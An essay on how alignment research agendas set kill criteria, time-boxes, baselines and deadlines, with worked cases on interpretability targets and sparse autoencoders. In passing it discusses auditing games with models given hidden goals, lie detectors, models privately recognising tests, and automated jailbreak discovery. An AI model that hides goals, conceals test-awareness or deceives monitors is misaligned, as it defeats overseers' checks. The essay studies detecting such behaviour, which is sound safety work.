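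A project led by Christina Lu under his supervision began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then found that the largest source of variation in their data on the model's internal activity seemed to correspond to this character. They could then test whether holding this activity at a high level would make the model harder to jailbreak and less inclined to flatter people, without reducing its abilities. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

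This is one successful project, though, and Lindsey's team had no particular reason to describe the ones that ended after two months without results. To judge the approach, an outsider would need to know how many projects began with an equally vague question and what happened to them.

Richard Ngo made a broader case for curiosity in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. He argued that people usually can't explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest approaches. Both could be right, because a field can depend on rare breakthroughs even if nearly all of its useful work is incremental.

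*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responded to the post with the example of Galileo. In 1609, Galileo impressed the Venetian Senate by using a telescope to spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay.

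Galileo had no kill criterion, but he was asking whether Copernicus was right, and that question helped him see why moons circling another planet were important. An exploratory team can have a question like this well before it has a threshold.

### How to set a time-box

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree that curiosity is valuable, but they think researchers are easily drawn into problems that are interesting and unimportant. They would let people explore freely within limits, beginning with the choice of what to explore. They recommend a *robustly useful setting*, one that looks worth studying for several reasons, so that an unexpected discovery is likely to matter. Examples include deception in deployed models and how models work through long chains of reasoning. The team excludes very small language models because their quirks may not appear in larger ones.

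It also excludes model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. One commenter objected that future systems will differ so much from current ones that a model organism with the right properties may be more informative than a real model. In the discussion that followed, both sides largely agreed that open-ended exploration works better on real models, while model organisms are suitable for testing a specific prediction. This suggests that a team should explore on a real model even if it later builds a model organism to check what it found.

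The researchers then set a time limit. Google DeepMind aims for two weeks, but the right length depends on the number of people and how long the experiments take. Work on new AI architectures, for example, needs more time. During this period the researchers don't have to think about proxy tasks, but at least once every few days they stop to ask whether they have found anything interesting, what the main idea is and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. These check-ins give people the feedback that Manso's model calls for, and because they have no pass mark, they don't discourage risky experiments.

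When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that can show whether their findings are real. This can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect, but the prediction should not rely only on interpretability concepts. For example, Google DeepMind considers it weak evidence when a component of a sparse autoencoder appears to represent awareness of tests, and better evidence when a pattern made from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails someone.

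If the researchers can't find a task but still want to continue, they may set one extension, also with a time limit. After that, they should abandon the approach, and they can spend the next two weeks on a different approach to the same problem. This partly answers Feyerabend, since a hard problem can remain on the agenda for years even though no single approach to it gets unlimited time.

The weakest point in this procedure is that researchers choose the test after seeing their results. Google DeepMind explicitly allows this, although doing so gives researchers the freedom that preregistration tries to remove. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they came across components that seemed to be active only when a model recognised the person or thing in a question. Changing these components could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.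 Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily cheat on such a test by searching for any change that affects how often the model says "I don't know". They found the result convincing because the search that produced the components hadn't involved refusals to answer.

A team can reduce this problem by treating the end of the time-box as the start of a small focused project. It writes down its prediction and the simplest rival explanation, then tests both on data it didn't use during the exploration. Choosing the task late also has an advantage, because a team that has never tried to improve its score on a task has had less opportunity to distort it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that a proxy task tends to drift further from the underlying goal the more researchers optimise it.

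### When looser rules are reasonable

A two-week time-box with one two-week extension ends after four weeks. Lindsey's team took a month or two to find a direction for the Assistant project, so under this rule they might have dropped it shortly before the discovery. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that Lindsey's team has good reasons to be less strict. Its members are among the first to examine new frontier models and can see private training data, so they are more likely to come across something important. They also have excellent *research taste*, the ability to tell which leads are worth following. Nanda and colleagues expect that these reasons will not apply to many of their readers.

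A lab can easily check whether a team has access to an unreleased model, but taste is harder to check, since most researchers who want more time probably believe they have good taste. The Google DeepMind team offers a partial check by advising researchers to consider switching to focused work if several rounds of exploration haven't confirmed anything interesting. A lab could also give longer time-boxes to researchers whose earlier explorations led to findings that held up.

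In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues respond to the concern that short time-boxes favour quick wins over breakthroughs. They say this might be true, and that members of their team disagree about how much undirected research to do. They think some of the field should do it, but they expect the field already does too much, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They therefore want the next researcher to move towards practical tests. They apply the same reasoning to fully reverse-engineering networks, which they now see as one bet among several.

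Whether this reply works depends on what other researchers are doing, which the Google DeepMind team admits it finds hard to judge. If most of the field followed its advice, the argument would start to favour curiosity again. An individual researcher therefore can't settle the question by looking only at their own project. A funder who sees many teams is better placed to settle it, and can reserve some money for people who won't have to show results for several years.

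The appendix also loosens the rule by letting readers treat the time-box as a check-in after two weeks, when they can decide to continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. This is hard to reconcile with the limit of one extension, because a good researcher almost always has more ideas. The looser version usefully makes continuing a conscious decision, but it would not stop someone determined to go on. A team should decide in advance which version it is using.

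### Deciding which rules a project needs

A project is ready for a kill criterion when the people working on it can describe a test result that would count against their idea. Two team members can check this by independently writing down the claim, the measure and the baseline, as in the June example, and comparing their answers.

| What the two members write | What the team should do |
|---|---|
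| The same claim and much the same test | Set a threshold and a deadline now |
| The same claim but different tests | Choose one test provisionally, work on it for a few days, then reconsider |
| Different claims, or only a question | Set a time-box that ends with a search for a testable prediction |

Before setting a threshold, the team should also ask whether it could pass the test without trying the new idea, as people in the lemonade experiment could by staying in the business district. If it could, the test isn't ready, even if everyone agrees on it.

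Google DeepMind calls the provisional test in the middle row a *tentative proxy task* and often recommends it to less experienced researchers. The team used this approach itself when it had many transcripts from training its Gemini 3 Pro model and no clear idea of what to do with them. The researchers looked for strange behaviour and for signs that the model knew it was in a test. They found some of both, including expressions of frustration, and reported that the work had been much less productive before they had a goal.

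A team could avoid criteria indefinitely by calling every project exploratory, so the agenda as a whole needs a limit on how many time-boxes can fail. If one time-box in five in a sound agenda leads to a finding that holds up, and the results are independent, six in a row would all fail by bad luck about 26% of the time, and twelve in a row about 7%. Stopping after six failures would be hasty, but a team using two-week time-boxes without extensions could complete twelve in about six months.

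## Choosing a test, a threshold and a deadline

Once a team agrees on what it is trying to show, it can usually think of several ways to test it, but some aren't worth running. A useful test is one that a working agenda will probably pass and a failing agenda probably won't. Testing a lie detector on the examples used to build it doesn't meet this standard, because even a bad detector will nearly always score well.

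### How much a result should change your mind

Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 20% chance of working. The researchers propose a test, and the funder guesses that they have a 70% chance of passing it if the agenda works and 20% if it doesn't. Of 100 agendas like this one, 20 would work, and 14 of those would pass. The other 80 wouldn't work, but 16 of those would pass too. Of the 30 that pass, 14 work, so after a pass the funder should put the chance that the agenda works at 47%. Of the 70 that fail, 6 work, so after a failure the chance is 9%.

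Bayes' rule gives the answer for any numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the agenda works before the test, *a* the chance of a pass if it works, and *b* the chance of a pass if it doesn't. The chance that it works after a pass is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The same calculation works for a failure, with 1 − *a* in place of *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *b*. The diagnostic power of a pass is *a*/*b*, which is 3.5 here, and that of a failure is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). One result of a test can be informative while the other is nearly useless. The table compares the funder's test with two more extreme ones, starting from 20% each time.

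| Test | Passes if the agenda works | Passes if it doesn't | Chance it works after a pass | Chance it works after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's test | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| A very hard test | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |
| A very easy test | 99% | 70% | 26% | 1% |

A very hard test would make a good milestone but a poor kill criterion, because almost everyone fails it. Astronomers ran a test like this when they looked for the shift of nearby stars. A very easy test would work better as a kill criterion, since passing it means little but a team that fails it should probably stop.

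Google DeepMind researchers use an informal version of this calculation to choose a proxy task. They ask whether success would make them believe they had made progress on their North Star, and if not, they look for a different task. That question covers only a pass, so a team writing a kill criterion should also ask whether a failure would make it believe the agenda was in trouble.

The funder's confidence after the test must also average out to the original 20%, and it does, with a 30% chance of ending at 47% and a 70% chance of ending at 9%. Nobody can design a test that they expect, on average, to raise their confidence. Researchers who expect a result to strengthen their case, but who would not lower their estimate much if it went badly, are making a mistake.

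### When a test is worth its price

Whether to run the test depends on how much the funder values success and how much work remains. Suppose the funder would give up 40 researcher-years of other research for a successful result, and finishing the agenda would take 10 more researcher-years of work. If the chance of success is 0.2, the agenda's expected value without a test is 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 researcher-years, so the funder should stop now.

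A test that costs one researcher-year changes this. The funder pays for the test, continues only after a pass, and can expect

0.30 × (0.47 × 40 − 10) − 1 ≈ 1.6.

The agenda is now worth pursuing because the funder can avoid most of the cost in most of the cases where the agenda would fail, even though its chance of success is no higher than before.

With these stakes, the funder should continue whenever the chance of success is above 10/40, or 25%. A test can be worth running only if one result would leave the chance above that line and another would leave it below. For example, if working agendas pass a test 90% of the time and failing ones pass it 70% of the time, a pass raises the chance of success only from 20% to 24%. The funder would stop after either result, so the test would use a researcher-year without changing the decision. Teams can easily propose such tests in good faith, because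 a 90% pass rate for working agendas sounds like a sign of a good test.

The starting estimate matters too. A researcher who gives the agenda a 50% chance of working would still give it 27% after it failed the funder's original test. That is above 25%, so this researcher should want to continue. The researcher and the funder could agree on everything about the test, including the measure and the threshold, and still disagree about whether to continue. They therefore also have to settle what to do after a failure, which usually means the person paying decides whose estimate counts.

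### How several tests combine

Funders often ask for more than one test, just as companies put a gate before each stage of a project. If an agenda that would work has a 70% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 34% chance of passing them all, so a funder who requires all three will stop 66% of such agendas. Each test looks reasonable by itself, so people may not notice how strict the combination is. The table applies four rules to the same kind of test.

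| Rule for continuing | False stops (share of working agendas) | False continuations (share of failing agendas) | Expected value before paying for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Pass all three tests | 66% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Pass at least two of three | 22% | 10% | 3.9 |
| Pass at least one of three | 3% | 49% | 1.9 |

Requiring two passes out of three makes both errors less likely than a single test does, but it takes more researcher time. Even if the funder runs the third test only when the first two disagree, the tests take about 2.3 researcher-years on average, which leaves about 1.5, slightly less than the 1.6 left by a single test. If each test took half as much researcher time, the funder should prefer the two-out-of-three rule.

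The last row describes a team that can keep trying until it passes. Researchers rarely propose this rule, but they follow it when they rerun a failed test with new settings and report the run that worked. After two retries, about half of the failing agendas have passed, so a criterion should specify how many attempts are allowed.

These figures assume the tests are independent. Three tests on the same small model with the same data tend to go well or badly together, so the second and third provide less information than the table suggests.

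### Paying for research in stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, analyze a more general version of this problem. They consider a project that has costs at each stage, pays off only when it is complete, and can end at any point. Spending on a stage brings the project closer to completion and also reveals something about how good the result will be. Their clearest example is a seismic test before drilling for oil. The test only provides information, but a company may sensibly pay for it even when it expects to lose money on the well, because it can decide not to drill if the results are bad.

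Their stopping rule uses the expected remaining cost *C*, the expected final benefit, and the standard deviation *σ* of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above a cutoff *m*. To find *m*, take a bell curve *Y* centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*, discard everything below *m*, and choose *m* so that the average of the rest equals the remaining cost:

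*C* = E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *m*].

If the remaining cost is 10, the funder should continue only if the expected benefit is at least 7.9 when the standard deviation is 5, or at least 3.0 when it is 10. When the standard deviation is 20, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is about −10. The cutoff becomes negative once the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost. The funder would never actually accept a negative benefit, because they could stop before the end. They are paying to find out whether the project is one of the rare very good ones.

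This supports funding long shots in alignment, provided somebody really will stop them. But the exact rule assumes that the funder can review the project continuously and that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman call this a "natural compromise", because one economist had argued that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost and another that it often falls more slowly. For many alignment agendas it probably falls more slowly, because the decisive test would be on systems that don't exist yet. The right to stop is worth less if the funder has spent most of the money before learning much.

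Even the simpler calculation omits partial success and the useful tools or trained people that a failed agenda may leave behind. A false stop may also do more harm than the table shows, because a disbanded team may be hard to reassemble. The payoff may depend on when the work is ready. Most importantly, nobody knows the true values behind the 70% and 20% figures.

The 20%, the share of failing agendas that would pass the test, is usually the harder number to estimate. In the funder's example, the test is worth its price as long as that share is below 40%, so the estimate can be off by a few points but not by a factor of two. A funder can estimate it by listing five or six agendas that the field gave up on and judging how many would have passed at the same age. If most would have, the test is too easy for a pass to justify continuing an agenda.

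### Finding a baseline that could win

Researchers can make a new method look good by comparing it with an old one that nobody tried hard to get working. Google DeepMind guards against this with what it calls *method minimalism*. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and designs something more complicated only if those fail. It therefore already has the simple methods' scores to compare against when it sets a threshold for the new method.

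The baseline also needs a fair share of effort. If two researchers spend six months on a lie detector and an afternoon on the baseline probe, a small lead for the detector might just reflect the extra tuning. A team could assign the probe to someone who wants it to win, and give that person the same data and similar computing power.

Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks was measured against a strong baseline, the participants in its bug bounty, who wanted to win money and had weeks or months to look. Anthropic compared their submissions with the output of an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of its safeguards against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours. Many people outside the company had a chance to beat the system, so the result is good evidence that the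 method works. Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the outcome itself, but it had stated the test eight months earlier.

The company wanted this system because it expects to face attackers more sophisticated than the people in its bounty programme. The result shows that the system can replace the bounty as a source of jailbreaks, but nobody from a state's team of specialists took part, so it doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against such a team.

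### Setting a threshold that someone can use

The easiest threshold to choose is one slightly above the current score. The team can probably reach it, but has no reason to think that doing so would help anyone. Google DeepMind's researchers had this problem with the approximation error of sparse autoencoders.

It's better to choose a threshold by starting from what someone would do with the result. Suppose a company wants to use a lie detector to monitor a million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a serious lie, and its staff can read 500 of them. A detector that catches 90% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and staff who read 500 alarms at random would find four or five of the lies. A detector that catches only 60% of lies but has a false-alarm rate of 0.04% would raise about 460 alarms a day, so the staff could read every one and find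 60 lies.

The threshold for this use is therefore something like "catches at least half of serious lies while raising no more than 500 alarms per million conversations". The company can work out this threshold before anyone has built a detector, because it depends on its staff and traffic. If the threshold is far beyond what the team can reach this year, the team can set an easier interim milestone. It should write the useful figure next to the interim one, so that people don't treat the interim figure as the goal, as the students in Liang's experiment did.

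A threshold also has to be far enough from the baseline that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The June criterion requires a lead of five percentage points over a probe. If the test set contains 200 lies and both methods catch about 85% of them, chance will often produce a gap of three or four points. With 2,000 lies, the usual gap is about one point. A team that can't get a bigger test set should require a bigger lead, or say in advance that a small one will count as inconclusive.

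### When researchers optimise the measure

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they aim at the measure itself. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically. This can happen without anyone cheating, because researchers try many versions, keep those with the best scores, and end up with one that suits the benchmark.

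In terms of Bayes' rule, optimisation raises the pass rate of agendas that don't work. In the funder's example, if tuning doubled that rate from 20% to 40%, a pass would raise the chance of success only to 30%. The test would then be worth only what it cost, even though it would look the same as when the funder approved it.

A team has several ways to slow this down. Someone outside the team can hold the final test data and run each method on it once. The outsider can include kinds of lie that the team has never seen, which is why the June criterion measures performance on lies absent from the training data. The team can also have two people spend a day trying to build something that passes the test without doing the job. If they succeed, other researchers may do the same by accident over a year.

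Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to change the proxy when it does. That is sensible, but a team that has just failed a test has a strong motive to conclude that the test was flawed. Its claim is more believable if it reports the flaw before seeing its score, or if the flaw made the test too easy.

### Calendar dates, effort and model generations

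Funders like *calendar deadlines* because grants and budgets follow the calendar, and everyone can see when a date has passed. But a team can reach the date without having done the work. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a security project from May 15 to September 30 because it had decided to put the resources into a different goal. If it had kept the earlier date as a kill criterion, the project would have failed it because nobody was working on the project.

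An *effort deadline* avoids this by limiting the resources a team uses, such as six researcher-months or a fixed amount of computing power. It works well when one scarce resource limits the research. But a neglected project can stay open indefinitely, because a team that does no work never reaches the limit. The June criterion prevents this by adding a date.

A *model-generation deadline* depends on AI progress, such as "The method must work on the next two frontier models" or "It must be ready before any company releases a model that can do a month of research by itself." This suits alignment research, which has to be ready before the systems it is for, but the deadline can easily arrive before the research is finished. In its roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of this kind, to audit each significantly more capable model before releasing it publicly, and warned that applying interpretability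 to a new model could take longer than the time before its release.

Progress has recently become harder to predict. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

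A team setting a deadline in October 2025 might give itself two years because it expects models to be too capable for its method by then. If models improve at twice the earlier pace, they will reach that level in one year. The team could then meet its deadline but finish a year too late, with a method for models that nobody uses any more. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, models would reach that level in about 18 months, and at three times the pace, in about eight.

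The estimate has weaknesses for this use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders may also be late to see a change in pace. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that this is hard to defend given the internal models.

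METR measured how fast models improve, but alignment research may not speed up at the same rate, so a team shouldn't simply halve its deadlines in response. AI can train probes and run experiments quickly, but people may take as long as ever to decide what the results mean. A team could measure its own speed-up by repeating a standard job every few months, such as reproducing an old experiment, and recording how long it takes. It can't rely on asking its staff. In informal polls at Anthropic, some put the speed-up as high as 12 times, and EconoTimes reports that METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

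Deadlines set in researcher time also need adjusting. Two researchers who direct hundreds of AI agents can run more experiments in a month than a whole team could two years ago, so a budget of six researcher-months no longer limits a project much. The budget should also limit the computing power the agents use.

Linking deadlines to capability solves part of the problem, but someone then has to measure capability. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In the same week that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. (Cotra works at METR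 but did not take part in the assessment.) The estimated speedup was a factor of two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so both readings are defensible. A team that uses a capability deadline should name the measurement and say what happens if the result is inconclusive. The simplest rule is to count an inconclusive result as reaching the deadline, so that the team reviews its work early instead of late.

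### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a company goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he hoped for a check-up like a brain scan that would have a high chance of finding a tendency to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and many other flaws. The 2027 goal is one of the best-known targets in alignment research, and reaching it would be very important. The following compares it with the seven parts of a complete criterion.

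| Part | What Amodei wrote | What a judge would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Researchers can diagnose a model's problems from its internals | Whether they find problems that other methods miss |
| Measure | "Model problems" | A list of problems, or some way to count them |
| Baseline | None | Audits that use only the model's behaviour |
| Threshold | "Reliably" and "most" | A detection rate and a false-alarm rate |
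| Deadline | "By 2027" | Whether this means the start of the year or the end |
| Action | None | What Anthropic will do if it misses |
| Person who decides | None | Someone outside the interpretability team |

Amodei wrote the essay to persuade people to work on interpretability, so it would be unfair to expect a full protocol. But with his wording, researchers who detect six of the ten problems they know about can say they have detected most problems, even though nobody knows how many others they missed.

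The 2027 date has a different weakness. In the same essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He wants to hurry because he thinks extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The 2027 target seems to be based on when people will need the method, and the later range on when researchers are likely to have it. Need is a good reason to set a goal, but if the agenda would probably miss the 2027 target even if it was on course for the 2030s, a miss would be weak evidence that the agenda was failing, and so a poor kill criterion.

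### Using auditing games to check the target

Researchers can't count the undiscovered problems in a real model, so they can't say what share they have found. One way around this is an *auditing game*, in which one group secretly gives a model a flaw and other groups try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Amodei describes the design as a red team that introduces a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams that look for it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. It is important that the blue teams don't know the problem beforehand, because someone who does can search a model's internals until they find a pattern that seems to fit it.

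This showed that auditors can find a flaw of this kind and that interpretability can help. It could not show that interpretability finds most problems, because all the teams were looking for the same one. It also did not show that the successful teams that used interpretability needed it. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar auditors with and without access to the model's internals, on many models.

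The threshold should depend on how a company would use the audit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious hidden problem, and auditors wrongly report one in 10% of sound models. If they detect 51% of problems, which is literally "most", a clean audit lowers the chance from 30% to 19%. Few people would release a dangerous model on that basis. If they detect 90%, a clean audit lowers it to about 5%. A complete version of the target might look like this, with invented figures:

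| Part | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Claim | Auditors who can examine a model's internals find serious problems that other auditors miss |
| Measure | Results on 150 models, of which 100 have a hidden problem from one of ten categories and 50 have none |
| Baseline | Equally skilled auditors with the same time and computing power, who see only the model's inputs and outputs |
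| Threshold | Detects at least 90% of the problems, reports a problem in no more than 10% of the sound models, and misses at most half as many problems as the baseline |
| Deadline | December 31, 2027, or the release of a model that can do a month of research by itself, whichever comes first |
| Action | If the auditors fail, Anthropic stops treating a clean internal audit as evidence that a model is safe to release |
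| Person who decides | An outside evaluator, who creates the problems and keeps the answers |

The test needs enough models to distinguish a real difference from luck. Suppose the two groups of auditors detect 90% and 80% of the problems. With 30 flawed models, they would detect 27 and 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100, the ten-point gap is about twice what chance alone would typically produce (the standard error). Human teams could hardly audit 150 models each, but AI agents can now do much of the auditing.

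In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They then gave these descriptions to agents on an automated benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the descriptions outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

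A planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, perhaps because the extra training leaves traces, so the evaluator should create the problems in several ways and keep some of those methods secret. Six months after releasing each real model, a company could also list the serious problems that users and researchers had found and check how many its auditors had reported beforehand. This test would miss problems that nobody had discovered, but auditors couldn't do well on it just by learning to recognise planted flaws.

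### Where the target stands

By December 2026, interpretability had become a regular part of Anthropic's safety work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output, and they confirmed the findings with other methods. Together with the benchmark, this is good evidence for the first row of the checkable version, that examining a model's internals can reveal problems that its output doesn't. It doesn't provide a detection rate across many kinds of problem.

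Anthropic's roadmap also included a more modest goal, which was to use interpretability by October 1, 2026 in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It retired the goal on October 19, reporting that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, included evidence from it. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The update did not compare what auditors found with and without interpretability, so readers cannot tell how much the methods added.

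That comparison will get harder to interpret. Lindsey, whose December 2026 update moved Anthropic's team towards nearer-term safety work, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors who rely on what a model writes may therefore miss more problems. Interpretability methods could then outperform them by a growing margin without detecting more problems than they do now, so the threshold needs a fixed detection rate as well as a lead over the baseline.

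## A worked case from interpretability: sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it made them a lower priority and published its test results and reasons. Other researchers ran similar tests at about the same time. Outsiders can therefore follow the agenda from early hopes to the decision to shrink it, and ask whether a criterion written at the start would have led to that decision sooner.

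### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer as it reads each word. In Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model used in most of the tests below, the list has 3,584 entries, loosely called neurons. The model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across all the neurons) and fits in extra directions by letting them overlap. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and three concepts, with dogs at (1, 0), cooking at (−0.5, 0.87) and France at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three, so you couldn't tell what the text is about from that neuron alone.

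An SAE tries to recover the separate concepts in two steps. The *encoder* has one component for each candidate concept. It measures how far the activity points in that component's direction, then sets anything below a threshold to zero. For a text about cooking, the measurements are −0.5 for dogs, 1 for cooking and −0.5 for France, so with a threshold of zero only cooking stays active. The *decoder* multiplies each active component's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which here gives back (−0.5, 0.87). In symbols, with *x* for the activity, *z* for the components and *x̂* for the reconstruction,

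*z* = σ(*xE* + *b*) and *x̂* = *zD* + *c*,

where *E* and *D* are tables of learned numbers, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and σ applies the threshold.

For a text about cooking in France, the activity is the sum of the cooking and France directions, (−1, 0). This encoder activates the right two concepts but gives each a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, so the decoder returns (−0.5, 0). Overlapping directions interfere with each other when active together, so the method works best when only a few concepts are active at a time.

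Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It learns its directions from a large collection of the model's activity, by minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active components multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. In the French cooking example, the total is 0.25 + 2λ. A larger λ leaves fewer components to read but makes the reconstruction worse. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives this loss for Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in August 2024. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 9B have from about 16,000 to a million components. In the versions that researchers tested most, roughly ten to a hundred are active on a typical word. Another language model then labels each component based on the texts that activate it most.

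*Loss recovered* measures how well the model works when researchers replace its activity with the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose the model's error in predicting text is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 if they delete the activity, and is 2.3 with the reconstruction. The SAE has recovered (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 97%, of the loss. This figure is close to 100% only because deleting the activity does so much damage. A rise in error from 2.0 to 2.3 can be as large as the gap between a model and a much smaller one.

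### A year of better reconstruction

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* showed that SAEs could find readable components in a very small model. The team at Google DeepMind hoped the method would turn any pattern of activity into something people could read. The team later judged that in the six months after Anthropic's paper it had learned little about whether this was possible. It had passed some basic tests, such as showing that the method didn't break on frontier models, and had found designs that recovered more loss with the same number of active components.

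Researchers can also score how well a component's label predicts when it will be active. But the average score can mislead too, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, the post that announced the team's decision in March 2025. If most of an SAE's components each responded to one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable components did all the reconstruction, the SAE would have an excellent average score and reconstruct the activity well. The post recommends giving more weight to components that are active more often.

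A test with known answers might have revealed the problem with reconstruction early. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an experiment on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. Artificial data can't show for certain how SAEs behave on real models, but it is easy to make, and a team could have run such a test in early 2024.

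The team did try some uses for SAEs in this period. In one set of research notes, Conmy and Nanda used them on an older model, GPT-2 XL, to study steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to change what it writes. But the team still measured progress mainly by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

### Casper's predictions about Anthropic's paper

On May 5, 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. The forecasting site Manifold reproduces the full list in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Interpretability researchers had already done the first three things on the list. Casper gave a 99% chance that people would look at the texts that activate some components and find them coherent, 95% that Anthropic would change the model's behaviour by adjusting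 hand-picked components, and 80% that it would show one hand-picked example of a useful kind of task.

The other seven were more demanding, and for most of them Casper wanted SAEs to compete with an existing technique. They included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data (25%), beating an efficient fine-tuning method called LoRA (20%), and detecting unusual events such as jailbreaks (15%).

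Anthropic published the paper on its Transformer Circuits Thread later that month. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that Anthropic had done the first three things and none of the others. Under Casper's scoring rule, the paper gained 1 − *p* for each thing it did and lost *p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the predicted probability. The paper scored −0.74, and Casper concluded that it had underperformed expectations.

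That score is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. A paper exactly as good as Casper expected could easily have scored this badly. If the predictions were independent, Casper's probabilities gave a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen.

The list was more useful for separating results that almost any SAE paper would contain from results that would show the method was worth using. The first three items were almost no help in judging whether it was. Some readers still thought Casper was too harsh, and one argued that learning whether SAEs work on a large model mattered in itself. Another asked why Anthropic's steering examples didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had not started from a fixed set of changes to make, and had not compared SAEs with other ways of making them.

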